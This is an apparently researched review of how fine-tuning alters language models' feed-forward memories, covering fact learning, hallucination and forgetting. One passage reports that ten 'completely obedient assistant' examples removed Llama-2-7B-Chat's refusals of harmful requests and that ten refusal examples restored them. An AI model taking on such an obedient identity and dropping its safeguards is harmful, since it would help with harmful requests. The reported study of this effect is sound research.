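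In *Understanding Affective Adaptation in Multimodal Foundation Models*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that training the gate, up or down projection alone gave similar results on emotion recognition and related tasks. They then trained all the matrices together and copied each matrix's changes into the base model separately. The gate's changes preserved the most performance. Removing the gate's changes from OneEmo, one of the tuned models, lowered performance by 5.5 points, more than removing any other matrix's changes.

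The importance of a matrix after joint training doesn't show that it was the best one to train. If several matrices could learn the task, training may put more of the change into one of them. The gate's importance is consistent with the idea that fine-tuning changes when cells are active, but the similar results from separate training suggest that the values could have learned the task too.

A different approach is to train both sets of keys and freeze the values. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, did this mainly to limit forgetting. They trained three models that accept images on five tasks in sequence, including counting objects, identifying birds and reading clocks. These are the average gains on each task just after training on it, in percentage points:

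| Model | Attention only | Keys only | Keys and values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 24.9 | 30.5 | 31.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 28.3 | 28.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 16.1 | 16.8 | 17.7 |

Freezing the values reduced the gain by less than one point in two of the models and by almost seven points, about a fifth, in LLaVA-NeXT. A model can therefore learn a lot without any change to its feed-forward values. The main comparison can't show that training the keys is better, because it has no model in which only the values were trainable.

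That isn't strong evidence of redirecting, because frozen values hardly limit a layer to its old content. Each layer of the Wikipedia model that Geva and colleagues studied has 4,096 values in a space of only 1,024 dimensions. A gated layer can mix that many vectors with positive and negative coefficients, so it can usually produce any desired output. Dugan and colleagues built a layer with random values and put all its facts in the up projection. A model whose keys alone were trained may therefore be using old memories in new situations, or it may have stored something new in the keys, and we can't tell which from its test scores.

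### Turning cells up or down

Some methods change the memory coefficients more directly. An early example is (IA)³, a method from 2022 that freezes the original weights and learns one multiplier, sᵢ, for each feed-forward cell:

mᵢ → sᵢmᵢ

(IA)³ also learns multipliers for the keys and values in attention. Each multiplier is the same for every input, so (IA)³ can strengthen a cell about coffee but can't directly make that cell respond to texts about trains. Training the keys is more flexible because it can raise a cell's coefficient on one text and lower it on another.

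InfoSteer aims to make fine-tuned models use more of their stored values. Deng, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Steering Information Utility in Key-Value Memory for Language Model Post-Training*, start from the idea that a few cells with large coefficients can drown out the rest. They propose two ways to spread the activity during supervised fine-tuning. One finds the cells with the smallest coefficients, by default 1% of each layer, and sets them to α times the layer's average coefficient. The other changes the training loss to

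L − λ(H₁ + H₂ + …)

where L is the usual prediction loss and H₁, H₂ and so on measure how evenly each layer spreads its coefficients over its cells. Each H is an entropy, which is highest when all the coefficients are equal, and λ sets how strongly training rewards an even spread.

Deng and colleagues tested InfoSteer on six Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On eight tests of common sense, science and reading, the first method beat ordinary fine-tuning by an average of 1.7 to 2.6 points, depending on the model. They also trained on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, and tested on other arithmetic problems. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score on these from 85.3 to 83.7, while InfoSteer raised it to 86.6.

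Deng and colleagues write that both methods beat ordinary fine-tuning on every benchmark, but on a test of social common sense the first method lowered Llama-3.2-1B's score from 79.5 to 76.0. The size of one gain is unclear, because the paper gives two scores, 93.5 and 95.5, for the same ordinarily tuned Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test. InfoSteer gains 2.8 points over the lower score and 0.8 over the higher one.

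It is also doubtful that the gains come from using more stored knowledge. Accuracy on knowledge questions rose by 4.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 1.1 points in math, which fits that explanation. But reading comprehension also rose by 4.3 points, and there the passage normally supplies the relevant facts. InfoSteer also doesn't freeze the values, so training could have changed what they contain.

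InfoSteer has a further problem in gated layers, where coefficients can be negative. Suppose four cells have coefficients of 1.5, 0.1, −0.2 and −1.4. The smallest is −1.4 and the average is 0. With α = 1, InfoSteer would set the fourth cell to 0, switching off a strongly active cell when the aim was to engage an unused one. The entropy formula has a similar problem because it treats the coefficients as shares of a total, and shares can't be negative. InfoSteer may improve accuracy, but the published formulas don't guarantee that any improvement comes from spreading activity over more memories.

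### LoRA on attention or on feed-forward layers

Developers more often choose between training attention and feed-forward layers than between training a feed-forward layer's keys and values. Hu and colleagues originally applied LoRA only to attention, and later advice is mixed. *PLoP* (2025) cites a recommendation to start with attention, a result in which feed-forward layers sometimes worked better, and a finding that the best choice depends on the model and the task.

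*LoRA Without Regret* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, compares LoRA on the feed-forward layers with LoRA on attention, controlling for size and learning rate. On Llama-3.1-8B, rank 128 on the feed-forward layers gives about 0.24 billion trainable parameters, and rank 256 on attention gives about 0.25 billion. The researchers tried a range of learning rates for each, and the feed-forward version learned better. Adding LoRA on attention to the feed-forward version brought no further benefit. They found the same pattern in a Qwen3 model and in reinforcement learning on math problems.

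Zhang and colleagues also found an advantage of 0.9 to 2.0 points for feed-forward layers in their emotion tasks, with similar numbers of trainable parameters. *Where Should LoRA Go?* (2026) reports that attention is the best target in two small hybrid models. But that comparison is with the recurrent parts that replace some of the attention in those models, so it doesn't contradict the advantage of feed-forward layers.

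None of these comparisons separates keys from values, because LoRA on a whole feed-forward layer trains both. The advantage could come from new content in the values or from better control of the old content. *DiaBlo* (2025) trains the gate and up projections separately from the down projection, but it groups the first two with attention's value matrix and the down projection with attention's output matrix. On GSM8K, training either group worked much better than training attention's query and key matrices.

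Training only attention can still change what the feed-forward layers contribute. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) applied LoRA to attention's query, key and value matrices, then intervened separately on the output of each attention and feed-forward layer to measure its effect on the model's predictions. Feed-forward layers accounted for 58.4% of the total measured effect, with little variation across four datasets of Chinese, English, code and dialogue. LoRA had left the feed-forward layers' own keys and values unchanged, so it could change their output only by changing their inputs.

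## Can fine-tuning add facts that the model can then use?

Fine-tuning can add facts to a model, but the model learns them slowly and often can't use them in a different wording or combine them with other facts. Adding a fact, unlike redirecting old knowledge, requires storing new content in the weights in a form the model can retrieve when asked a question.

### How tuning changes a model's choice of words

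Instruction tuning seems to add little knowledge, judging by which words it changes. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had a tuned model respond to 1,000 requests. At each token, they gave the base model the same request and the response so far, then checked where the tuned model's choice ranked among the base model's predictions. Llama-2-7B and its chat version had the same top choice at 77.7% of tokens, and the chat version's choice was among the base model's top three at 92.2%.

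The remaining tokens mostly concerned style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". In one response about a dog breed, the base model also ranked "Chihuahua" and the details of the dog's weight and length first. Vicuna and the instruction-tuned Mistral gave similar results.

The percentages alone are weak evidence, because a fact can depend on a single word. Replacing "Canberra" with "Sydney" in a 100-token answer about Australia's capital changes about 1% of the text and makes the answer wrong. The base model also has help, because it only has to continue a response that the tuned model has begun. The kind of token that changed is more informative. If tuning had added many facts, many of the changed tokens should have been names, dates and numbers.

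A second experiment avoids the head-start problem. Lin and colleagues gave base models a general instruction and three sample assistant-style responses. Strong base models prompted this way matched or beat tuned models such as Mistral-7B-Instruct. Three samples can't contain the facts needed for 1,000 different requests, so the base model must have supplied most of them.

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, made the same word-by-word comparison with models they had tuned themselves. With LoRA, the changes were small and concentrated in the first 5% of each sentence. Full fine-tuning caused larger changes throughout the sentence, and the responses became less accurate. A GPT-4 grader rated Llama 2 models tuned with LoRA on 1,000 examples more factual than the same models after full fine-tuning on 326,000.

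Full fine-tuning added content, but the models often used it in the wrong place. When a response contained an error, Ghosh and colleagues could often find the wrong words in a training example on a similar subject. The models also made some errors because they imitated long training responses and invented details when they ran out of facts.

However, Ghosh and colleagues trained the LoRA and fully fine-tuned versions at the same learning rate, which may suit full fine-tuning better. The small changes under LoRA could partly reflect weaker training. They also caution that their conclusion concerns instruction data, which mostly teaches a style of response, and that other training data might add knowledge.

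More recent models show the same stability under LoRA. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, tuned Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on about 123,000 examples. The models' MMLU scores stayed at 74.3 and 65.8, so tuning neither added nor removed much of the general knowledge that MMLU tests. However, the training data wasn't meant to teach that knowledge.

### Training against the model's own answers

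Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, tested more directly whether new knowledge helps. They gave base models multiple-choice questions in medicine, history, engineering and law, with a few solved examples in the prompt, and recorded their answers. They then built three training sets of equal size:

- The harmonious set contained questions that the base model had answered correctly.
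- The incompatible set contained questions it had got wrong, with the correct answers.
- The self-aligning set contained the same questions as the incompatible set, but with the base model's own wrong answers.

Models trained on the harmonious set did best, beating those trained on the incompatible set by an average of 11 to 15 points on three kinds of test. But the harmonious questions were probably also easier, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new knowledge. The other two sets use identical questions, so comparing them is fairer. Training on the wrong answers gave better results than training on the correct ones, by 5 to 10 points on average and in 45 of the 48 combinations of model, subject and test.

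Ren and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning works by connecting instructions to what the model already knows, and that teaching it facts that conflict with that knowledge does harm. All their test questions were about other facts, so the tests don't show whether the models learned the conflicting ones. Models that could answer reworded questions about those facts without losing accuracy on other questions would be evidence against their view.

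The incompatible set also has a flaw that could explain much of the harm. The base model's top answer to every question in it is wrong. A model can therefore do well in training by learning to avoid that answer, which would make it fail questions it used to get right. After training on the incompatible history questions, Mistral-7B scored 29% on related MMLU questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing. It scored 68% after training on the harmonious set.

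Two other results fit this explanation. Mixing the incompatible and self-aligning sets usually worked better than using either alone, and in a mixture the model can't rely on always avoiding its favoured answer or always choosing it. Adding the relevant facts to the incompatible training questions also raised the average score from 35.6 to 42.8. With the facts in the prompt, the model could choose the correct answer without learning anything that conflicted with its weights.

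### Learning new facts slowly

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied what happens when a model does learn the new facts. They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and questions such as "Where is Paris located?" To test whether the model already knew a fact, they put each question into ten prompts, collected 170 answers, and labelled the fact "Unknown" if none was right. They divided the known facts into three categories, from those the model always got right with its most likely answer to those it got right only occasionally, when they sampled less likely answers.

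They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of the same size but with different shares of Unknown facts. The model learned the Unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Its accuracy on new questions peaked after 5 to 10 passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned every example, but its accuracy on new questions had fallen.

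A simple formula described the test accuracy, in per cent, throughout training (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned, and u is the same share for Unknown examples. Suppose half the training set is Unknown. The formula gives 36.9 + 3.65 = 40.6% when the model has learned all the known examples and none of the Unknown ones, and 36.4% when it has learned everything. The actual scores for such a set were 43.0% at the peak and 38.8% at the end, so the formula is about two points too low but predicts the 4.2-point drop almost exactly.

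When Gekhman and colleagues removed the Unknown examples and trained for just as long, accuracy hardly fell, so longer training alone doesn't explain the drop. The harm also extended to other types of question. For example, learning new facts about where places are could reduce accuracy on questions about who founded a company.

Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit of giving answers it has no basis for. To test this, they replaced the answers to the Unknown examples with "I don't know". The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, and this accuracy didn't fall with further training. But it got only 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for the model that always answered. The experiment also can't show that a guessing habit was the cause, because relabelling the examples removed the new facts as well as the guesses.

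New facts may also interfere with old ones, as in the two-cell layer, where editing one answer also changed another. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites some evidence for this, namely that answers a model has just learned become more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

The original study used only one model, but *From Parameters to Prompts* (2025) followed the same procedure with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B and found similar effects. The gap between models trained on known facts and those trained on unknown facts grew as training continued.

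### Which layers learn the new facts

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models and added a test of which layers learn the facts. They trained on 8,000 facts the model already knew and 8,000 it didn't, updating only attention, only the feed-forward layers, or the whole model. These are the accuracies for Qwen-2.5-1.5B:

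| Part of the model trained | New facts | Known facts used in training | Known facts not used in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward layers | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Whole model | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Whole model, without new facts | not trained | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training attention alone taught the model to answer questions in the required format, but taught it almost none of the new facts. Training the feed-forward layers alone taught it nearly as many new facts as training the whole model, with the same loss of old facts. This is strong evidence that learning the format and learning the facts depend on different parts of the network. The result is also notable because this was a Qwen model, and recall in that family had seemed to depend more on attention than on the feed-forward layers.

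The result doesn't rule out attention storing new facts, since it did so in small transformers that Nichani and colleagues had trained. The feed-forward layers have more parameters, and a higher learning rate or longer training might have helped attention more. The experiment also trained keys and values together, so it can't show which of them hold the new facts.

### Facts that a model can recite but not retrieve

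A model that repeats a sentence from its training data may not have stored the fact in a form it can use to answer questions. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with invented biographies of 100,000 people, each with six attributes. They later used the same kind of biographies to measure bits per parameter. One biography gives Anya Briar Forger's birth date, October 2, 1996, in its first sentence and her employer, Meta Platforms, in its fifth.

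They trained models from scratch on biographies of a group of people, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the group, and then tested them on questions about the other half. The fine-tuning taught the models the question format without revealing the test answers. When the training text had only one biography per person, the models could reproduce it but answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly. Training for longer, using a larger model or changing the fine-tuning settings didn't solve the problem.

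Accuracy rose to over 96% when each person had five biographies that stated the same facts in different words, with the sentences in random order.

The order of the sentences helps explain the difference. If Anya's employer always comes after her birth date, birthplace, university and major, the model can learn to predict "Meta Platforms" from the combination of those details, which identifies her as well as her name does. In key-value terms, it has stored the employer under a key that matches the whole passage. The question "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" contains only her name, so it may not activate that key. When the sentences are in random order, the employer can come first, so her name is the only clue that is always there.

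Allen-Zhu and Li checked this by training simple classifiers to read the attributes from the model's hidden states. When the model had been trained on varied text about each person, the classifiers could read nearly all the attributes from the hidden states at the person's name. When it had seen only a single biography of each person, the information was spread over the tokens after the name. This fits the earlier tracing results, in which models retrieved facts about a subject at the end of its name.

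When the training data included several biographies for each person in one group, the models also answered questions more accurately about everyone else, who had only one each. The models seem to have learned a general way of storing facts under names, so some new facts may not need many rewordings.

### Mixing the questions with the facts

Another remedy is to include questions in training from the start. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on all the biographies together with questions about half the people, the models correctly answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half, even when each person had only one biography. The models seem to have learned from the questions first and only then connected that knowledge to the biographies. The researchers compare this to studying to pass a test.

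These models learned everything from invented biographies, and a model that already understands ordinary language might need less help. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues, in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, a March 2026 conference paper that appeared without peer review, tried the same comparison on the pretrained Llama-3.2-3B. They used 10,000 people with one biography each, always in the same order. In two-stage training, the model learned the biographies first and the questions afterwards. In mixed training, it learned both together. These are the accuracies on questions about people for whom it had seen only the biography:

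| Attribute, in order of appearance | Two-stage training | Mixed training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| Average | 35.9% | 74.7% |

Both models could still complete more than 97% of the biographical statements correctly, so the two-stage model had retained the facts. Its accuracy fell from each attribute to the next, as one would expect if each fact's key included the text before it. The birth date comes almost directly after the name, while the employer comes after four other attributes. Blood type is an exception, but it is easier to guess because there are only eight common types.

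Zhang and colleagues compared hidden states from questions and biographies just before the feed-forward layer adds its output. In the two-stage model, a classifier trained on the questions did much worse on full biographies. The gap shrank to less than 10 points when they shortened the biographies to the relevant sentence, so the long preceding text seems to explain more of the gap than the difference between a statement and a question. In the mixed model, the hidden states from full biographies and questions were more alike, which makes it easier for both to activate the same memory.

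Mixed training also used about 46% more updates, which may have contributed to its advantage. But the two-stage model had already learned its training data almost perfectly, and Pythia, another open model, showed a similar gap. The main practical difficulty is that developers would need questions about many of the new facts and would have to train on the questions and facts together.

### Combining a new fact with another

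Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, tested whether models can combine new facts or only recall them to answer direct questions. They call the difference between recalling and combining facts the Knowing–Using Gap. They fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on facts from a biomedical and an academic database. Before fine-tuning, the models could answer at most about 6% of the questions.

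In the chaining task, a model might learn that the embryo expresses the gene IGFBP3, and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The test question asks which drug targets the genes that the embryo expresses. In the intersection task, a model learns that the protein ALB carries each of two drugs, then has to name a protein that carries both. These are the results for four of the models on biomedical facts:

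| Model | Recall | Chaining | Chaining after patching | Intersection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 44.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% | 77.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 99.4% | 10.2% | 31.6% | 87.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% | 79.5% |

The models recalled almost every fact but could rarely chain two of them. The high intersection scores are weaker evidence of combining facts than they seem, because a model can often succeed by repeating an answer it learned for one of the drugs. Repetition fails in chaining because the answer to the first question is a gene, while the test asks for a drug.

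To find out why chaining fails, Dai and colleagues used a method they call self-patching. They ran the test question through the model, copied the hidden states at the first entity's name ("embryo") from one layer, inserted them at another layer, and let the model continue. This adds no text and changes no weights. They tried every pair of layers and reported the most effective one, which raised chaining accuracy on biomedical facts to between 32% and 54%.

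The best patches moved hidden states into the middle layers from earlier or later ones. The researchers conclude that the model has stored the new facts, but that they don't reach the middle layers in a form the model can use for reasoning. They suggest this happens because the training error becomes very small once a model can recall a fact, so further training does little to make the fact available elsewhere.

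Part of the gain comes simply from disturbing the model. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, patching in hidden states from an unrelated fact raised chaining accuracy from 7.8% to 15.0%, compared with 44.0% for the relevant hidden states. Choosing the best layers requires knowing the right answers, so patching can diagnose the problem but can't be used to answer new questions.

The patches from later layers also have a simpler explanation. Suppose a model finds "IGFBP3" by layer 20, but retrieves facts about genes in layers 10 to 15. It then has the gene only after passing the layers that could supply the drug. Copying the later hidden state into layer 10 lets the model use those layers again. This problem could affect two facts from pretraining just as much as two new ones, so the gap may not be specific to fine-tuning. *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models* (2023)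 had already found that pretrained models can't use all the facts they have stored. RoBERTa had stored more facts than GPT-Neo but did no better on a task that required them.

Writing out the intermediate step gives the model another pass through its layers. When Dai and colleagues prompted the models to reason step by step, chaining accuracy in Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 12.4% to 39.0%, a gain about 70% as large as the one from patching. The smallest Qwen model reached only 13.2%. So the larger model can use many of the new facts when it reasons step by step, and its low initial score mostly reflects the difficulty of chaining facts in one pass.

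Dai and colleagues also tried to correct the problem during training by adding a penalty to the usual prediction loss:

loss = L + λ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

L is the prediction loss, h_mid is the hidden state at the entity's name halfway through the network, and h_late is the hidden state at the same position three-quarters of the way through. Training treats h_late as fixed, so the penalty, weighted by λ, pulls the middle state toward the later one. The method doesn't need chaining questions in the training data or patching afterwards.

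The penalty raised chaining accuracy by about 95% (relative) in two Qwen models and about 20% (relative) in two Llama models, without reducing recall. Applying it to the tokens before the name, or between two late layers, brought little or no benefit, which supports the idea that new facts need to be available in the middle layers. But the two smaller Qwen models scored only 8% to 11% without patching, and a model that starts near that level would still fail to answer about four in five chaining questions correctly after doubling its accuracy.

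## How much old knowledge does fine-tuning destroy?

Training a model on something new often makes it fail questions it used to answer, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, learning new facts made Qwen-2.5-1.5B worse at recalling old ones. This drop doesn't show whether tuning overwrote the old facts or left them in the weights, where the questions no longer bring them out, as with the content suppressed by preference training and unlearning.

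### The restoration test

One way to find out is to train the tuned model briefly on other data and see whether the old answers return. If a model needed tens of thousands of steps to learn some facts and gets them back in a few hundred, it probably still had them.

But restoration involves training, so the model may have relearned some of the knowledge that returns. Relearning is easier if part of a fact has survived. Suppose tuning changes the "Paris" value in the two-cell layer from (2, 0) to (1.1, 0.9). With coefficients of 1 and 0.2, the output is now (1.1, 1.3), or "Rome". If brief training on other questions lowers every score for "Rome" by 0.3, the output becomes (1.1, 1.0) and the answer is "Paris" again, although the value has lost almost half of its "Paris" content. A recovered answer therefore shows that enough of the fact survived to produce it, but the fact may still be damaged.

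### Apparent forgetting, then real loss

Zhang, Cao and colleagues, in *Pattern Shifting or Knowledge Losing?* (2024), applied this test throughout instruction tuning. They tuned Llama 2 on Alpaca for ten passes, then trained models from different stages on ordinary web text to get them used to plain text again. To avoid teaching new facts, they chose about 40,000 passages that a Llama model could already predict well, and used only as many tokens as one pass through Alpaca.

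Instruction tuning steadily raised the models' perplexity on web text, and restoration brought it back to about the base model's level, even after ten passes. On MMLU and the science questions in ARC, the tuned 7-billion-parameter model mostly scored below the base model during the first four passes, but restoration raised its scores to the base level or higher. After that, the restored models stayed below the base model. Zhang and colleagues call the early stage pseudo forgetting and the later one actual forgetting. In the 13-billion-parameter model, actual forgetting began after two passes.

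The small amount of familiar text makes it unlikely that restoration taught the models many test answers. However, the comparison lacks a base model trained on the same web text. Some restored models beat the original base model, possibly because of the additional text. If that text would also have improved the base model, forgetting began earlier than the paper reports.

The 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU scores were all between about 41% and 47%, so even ten passes lowered them by only a few points. The tests were all multiple-choice, so they may miss the loss of facts that a model can still recognise but no longer recall.

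Zhang and colleagues suggest that actual forgetting comes from the model memorising the Alpaca answers and becoming overconfident. Memorisation increased with each pass and partly survived restoration, but they didn't test whether preventing it would have saved the old knowledge.

### Testing facts that restoration can't teach

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) controlled for relearning by using invented people, as Allen-Zhu and Li had done to study recall. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 people, then on questions about them, and finally on questions about 20,000 new people. Within the first 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

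To test whether the facts were gone, the researchers took saved versions of the model, retrained each for one pass on questions about half of the original people, and tested it on the other half. Relearning one person's birthday doesn't reveal anyone else's, so a model that had lost the facts about the second half would have scored close to zero. Accuracy on that half recovered to nearly 100% in the version saved 150 steps into training on the new people, and to 96% in the version saved at the end. Retraining therefore reversed all but about four percentage points of the large drop in accuracy.

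This is much stronger evidence than quick recovery alone. But the model had learned each original fact thoroughly, and rare facts from ordinary pretraining may be easier to lose. Restoration also changed the whole model, so the result doesn't show whether tuning had disturbed the feed-forward keys, attention or some other part.

Zheng and colleagues also restored a real model's refusals. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples that gave it the identity of a completely obedient assistant, and the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten refusals of other harmful requests brought the share back to about 99%. It is harder to rule out that the model relearned this behavior than it is with birthdays, because ten refusals can teach a general habit of refusing, but ten people's birthdays can't teach the model anyone else's.

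"Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models" attributes the apparent forgetting to a loss of "task alignment", the ability to apply existing knowledge to a task. The first 150 steps of fine-tuning mostly changed the weights along the same directions as the earlier question training, which fits the idea that these steps undid that training. Later steps changed the weights along very different directions, especially in the lowest layers.

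They use a simplified model to explain how such changes could leave the old information in place. Suppose a layer turns the input X into WX, and training changes W to W + ΔW. If WᵀΔW = 0, then

(WX)ᵀ(ΔWX) = Xᵀ(WᵀΔW)X = 0

so the change in the output is at right angles to every old output. For example, an output of (2, 0, 0) might become (2, 0, 1). The original 2 is still there, but later layers now receive an unfamiliar vector and may respond differently. The analysis covers only stacks of linear layers, without attention or the non-linear functions of real feed-forward layers, so it shows that forgetting could happen this way without establishing that it does.

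### Freezing the lowest layers

Zheng and colleagues propose freezing the input embeddings and the lowest layers while the model learns the new task. This raised final accuracy on the original people to 44%, compared with 11% under ordinary training, while accuracy on the new people stayed above 99%. The best of four existing methods that needed no old data reached 23% on the original people with the same level of accuracy on the new people. Mixing in 20% of the old questions raised accuracy on the original people to 77%, but requires keeping the old data. Freezing prevents only part of the apparent forgetting, since 44% is less than half of what restoration recovered.

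In real models, the effect of freezing layers depended on how much the model had to learn. Over a sequence of eight instruction tasks, freezing three layers raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average score from 47.4 to 53.2. When the same model had to learn 10,000 edited facts in ten batches, freezing one layer after the first batch raised the success rate from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing six layers from the start lowered it to 51.5%.

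Freezing six layers also kept Llama-2-7B-Chat refusing almost all harmful requests after fine-tuning on the ten obedience examples. However, learning the new behaviour in that test means losing the old one, so the model may have kept refusing because it learned very little.

### Bringing back a skill without more training

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, tested a fine-tuned model for hidden abilities without changing its weights any further. They tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with LoRA on six tasks in sequence, then tested it on other material in two forms. In the knowledge form, the model completes a sentence such as "The capital city of Japan is". In the instruction form, it chooses the number of the right answer from a list.

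After all six tasks, average accuracy had risen by 1.9 points in the knowledge form and fallen by 10.2 points in the instruction form. The model had therefore become worse at following the instruction but no worse at identifying the facts. Both forms only compare the likelihoods of given answers, so a model that keeps its score in the knowledge form may still fail to produce the answer when it isn't given any to choose from.

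Jiang and colleagues then looked for an internal signal that makes the model follow a particular instruction, which they call an instruction vector:

1. They give the model several solved examples of a task, followed by a new question, and average each attention head's output at the last token over many such prompts.
2. They shuffle the answers in the examples, which usually makes the model answer wrongly. They replace one head's output with its average from step 1 and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
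3. They select the ten heads with the largest average effect across tasks and add up those heads' average outputs for the task.

In one demonstration, adding this kind of signal raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 24% to 68%. Removing it from a model that did well lowered accuracy from 52% to 0%.

Jiang and colleagues report that the vectors changed little when the model forgot a skill, and that adding the right vector back could restore the skill. They conclude that fine-tuning mostly adds specialised ways of responding that override the old ones. Relearning can't explain the recovery, because adding a vector involves no training. The vector is also an average over many questions, so it can't contain the answer to each of them.

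But adding a vector supplies part of the skill from outside. The recovery shows that the rest of the network can still respond to the signal, though the tuned model may not be able to produce that signal itself when it reads an instruction. The vector also comes entirely from attention heads, so while the recovery supports the idea that tuning redirects existing knowledge, it doesn't directly test the feed-forward keys or values.

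A training method based on these vectors gives some further support. It adds the old vector at full strength at the start of training and gradually removes it, while a penalty keeps the model's predictions close to those it makes with the vector. On the six tasks, ordinary LoRA training lowered the average score on other tests from 52.8 to 48.7, whereas this method raised it to 54.8. The two methods scored almost the same on the new tasks, at 47.6 and 47.2.

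These experiments used a single base model, Llama 2. In a follow-up, *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found that forgetting depends on both the model and the tasks it learns, so the numbers may not carry over to other models.

### Writing new facts into rarely used slots

Other researchers try to prevent damage by choosing which memories training can change. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) did this with a memory layer, which is designed for looking things up. Before pretraining their 22-layer model with 1.3 billion parameters, they replaced the feed-forward part of layer 12 with a memory layer.

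The memory layer has one million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, it computes a query from the hidden state, finds the 32 slots whose keys match best, and returns

y = s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + … + s₃₂v₃₂

The weights sᵢ come from a softmax over the 32 matches, and every other slot contributes exactly zero. Four such lookups run in parallel, and a gate then adjusts the result to fit the current hidden state.

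To teach the model something new, Lin and colleagues repeat these steps for each batch of text:

1. Run the batch through the model and count how often it reads each slot.
2. Score each slot by how heavily this batch uses it compared with general text.
3. Update the values of the highest-scoring slots, and freeze the keys, the other values and the rest of the model.

The score comes from TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find the words most characteristic of a document:

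score(i) = (reads of slot i / reads of all slots) × log[(B + 1) / (bᵢ + 1)]

B is the number of background batches of pretraining text, here 1,000, and bᵢ is the number of those that read slot i. Suppose a batch makes 10,000 reads. Slot 1 gets 100 of them, but 999 background batches also read it, so its score is 0.01 × log(1,001/1,000), or 0.00001. Slot 2 gets 20 reads, but only nine background batches read it, so its score is 0.002 × log(1,001/10), or 0.009. Slot 2 ranks far higher although the batch reads it less. Slot 1 probably does something general, such as helping with grammar, and changing it would affect almost every text.

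Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 facts from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions. Each batch contained 64 rewordings of one fact, and they updated 500 slots per batch. To measure forgetting, they then tested the model on NaturalQuestions, another set of factual questions. F1, which scores the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, fell by 89% after full fine-tuning, 71% after LoRA and 11% after sparse memory fine-tuning. Sparse memory fine-tuning learned the new facts at least as well as the other two methods.

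These percentages are losses from a low starting point. In the paper's additional results, the ordinary model scored only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions when the learning rate was too low to change it much. The sparse method used plain gradient descent while the other two used AdamW, but this difference doesn't explain its advantage. When all three used AdamW, the sparse method still forgot less. When the other two used plain gradient descent, they learned fewer facts and still forgot more than they did at low learning rates.

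The memory layer doesn't protect old knowledge by itself; the choice of slots to update also matters. Full fine-tuning of the same memory model caused severe forgetting. Updating every slot that a batch read caused more forgetting than updating only the selected ones, with no gain in learning. Selecting slots by their read counts alone, without comparing those counts with the ones for general text, also caused more forgetting.

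To see how the model stores a fact, Lin and colleagues looked for the slots it reads both in every rewording of the fact and when it answers the question. They typically found 100 to 500 per fact. The name of the cat in the television series *Rising Damp* had 169 shared slots, but updating 25 was enough to teach the answer. Even in a layer designed as a memory, a fact doesn't have a slot of its own, though training can add a fact by changing a few dozen slots.

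This method is closer to overwriting than to redirecting, because it freezes the keys and stores the new content in the values. It causes little damage because the model seldom uses those values when processing general text. Training the right values can therefore work well, regardless of how training all the values compares with training all the keys.

### Adding a memory to a finished model

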